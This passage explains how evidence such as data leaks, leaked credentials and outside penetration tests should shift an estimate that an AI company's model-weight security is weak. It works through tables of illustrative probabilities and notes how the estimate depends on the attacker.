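A second leak would raise the original 38% to about 48%, but only if it were independent of the first. Leaks at one company often share a cause, such as a hurried release process, and researchers who have found one fault tend to look for more. A second leak in the same month should therefore raise the figure by less.

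If someone has looked for leaks at the company and found none, the estimate falls to 16%. For an obscure company that no researcher has examined, the lack of a known leak should barely change the estimate.

### Evidence that would change the estimate more

Evidence is informative when it is much more common at companies with weak security than at those with strong security. The next table uses the same 30% starting point and additional invented probabilities.

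| Evidence | Chance at a weak company | Chance at a strong company | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of chats or marketing files | 80% | 55% | 38% |
| The same fault again a year after the company learned of it | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| A leaked credential that the systems holding the weights accept | 20% | 4% | 68% |
| Outside testers copy the weights without anyone noticing | 60% | 5% | 84% |
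| The same testers try and fail | 40% | 95% | 15% |

A repeated fault is more informative than a first one because the company has had time to find the cause. A repeated fault would matter most in a control that also protects the model weights, such as the rules for replacing credentials. Two releases of Claude Code included a source map, which is better evidence about the release process than about how the weights are stored.

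The severity of a credential leak depends more on what the credentials give access to than on how many there were. One key to the systems that hold the model weights matters more than 1,000 keys to a test copy of the website. Outsiders usually cannot legally find out what a key gives access to, because they would have to try it on systems they have no permission to enter. The company or an independent investigator could publish the answer once the key no longer works.

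An outside test is the most useful evidence in the table and can also reassure people, but its value depends on the testers. A week-long test by testers imitating ordinary criminals might reveal little about what a patient employee with authorised access could do. The company should disclose how long the test lasted, what access the testers started with and whether the security staff knew about it.

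The starting estimate also depends on the attacker. For professional criminals, 30% may be a reasonable guess, and a good test could change it considerably. For a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, the estimate should start close to 100%, because RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach the security level meant to stop such an operation. A leak from the company's website could therefore hardly raise the estimate.
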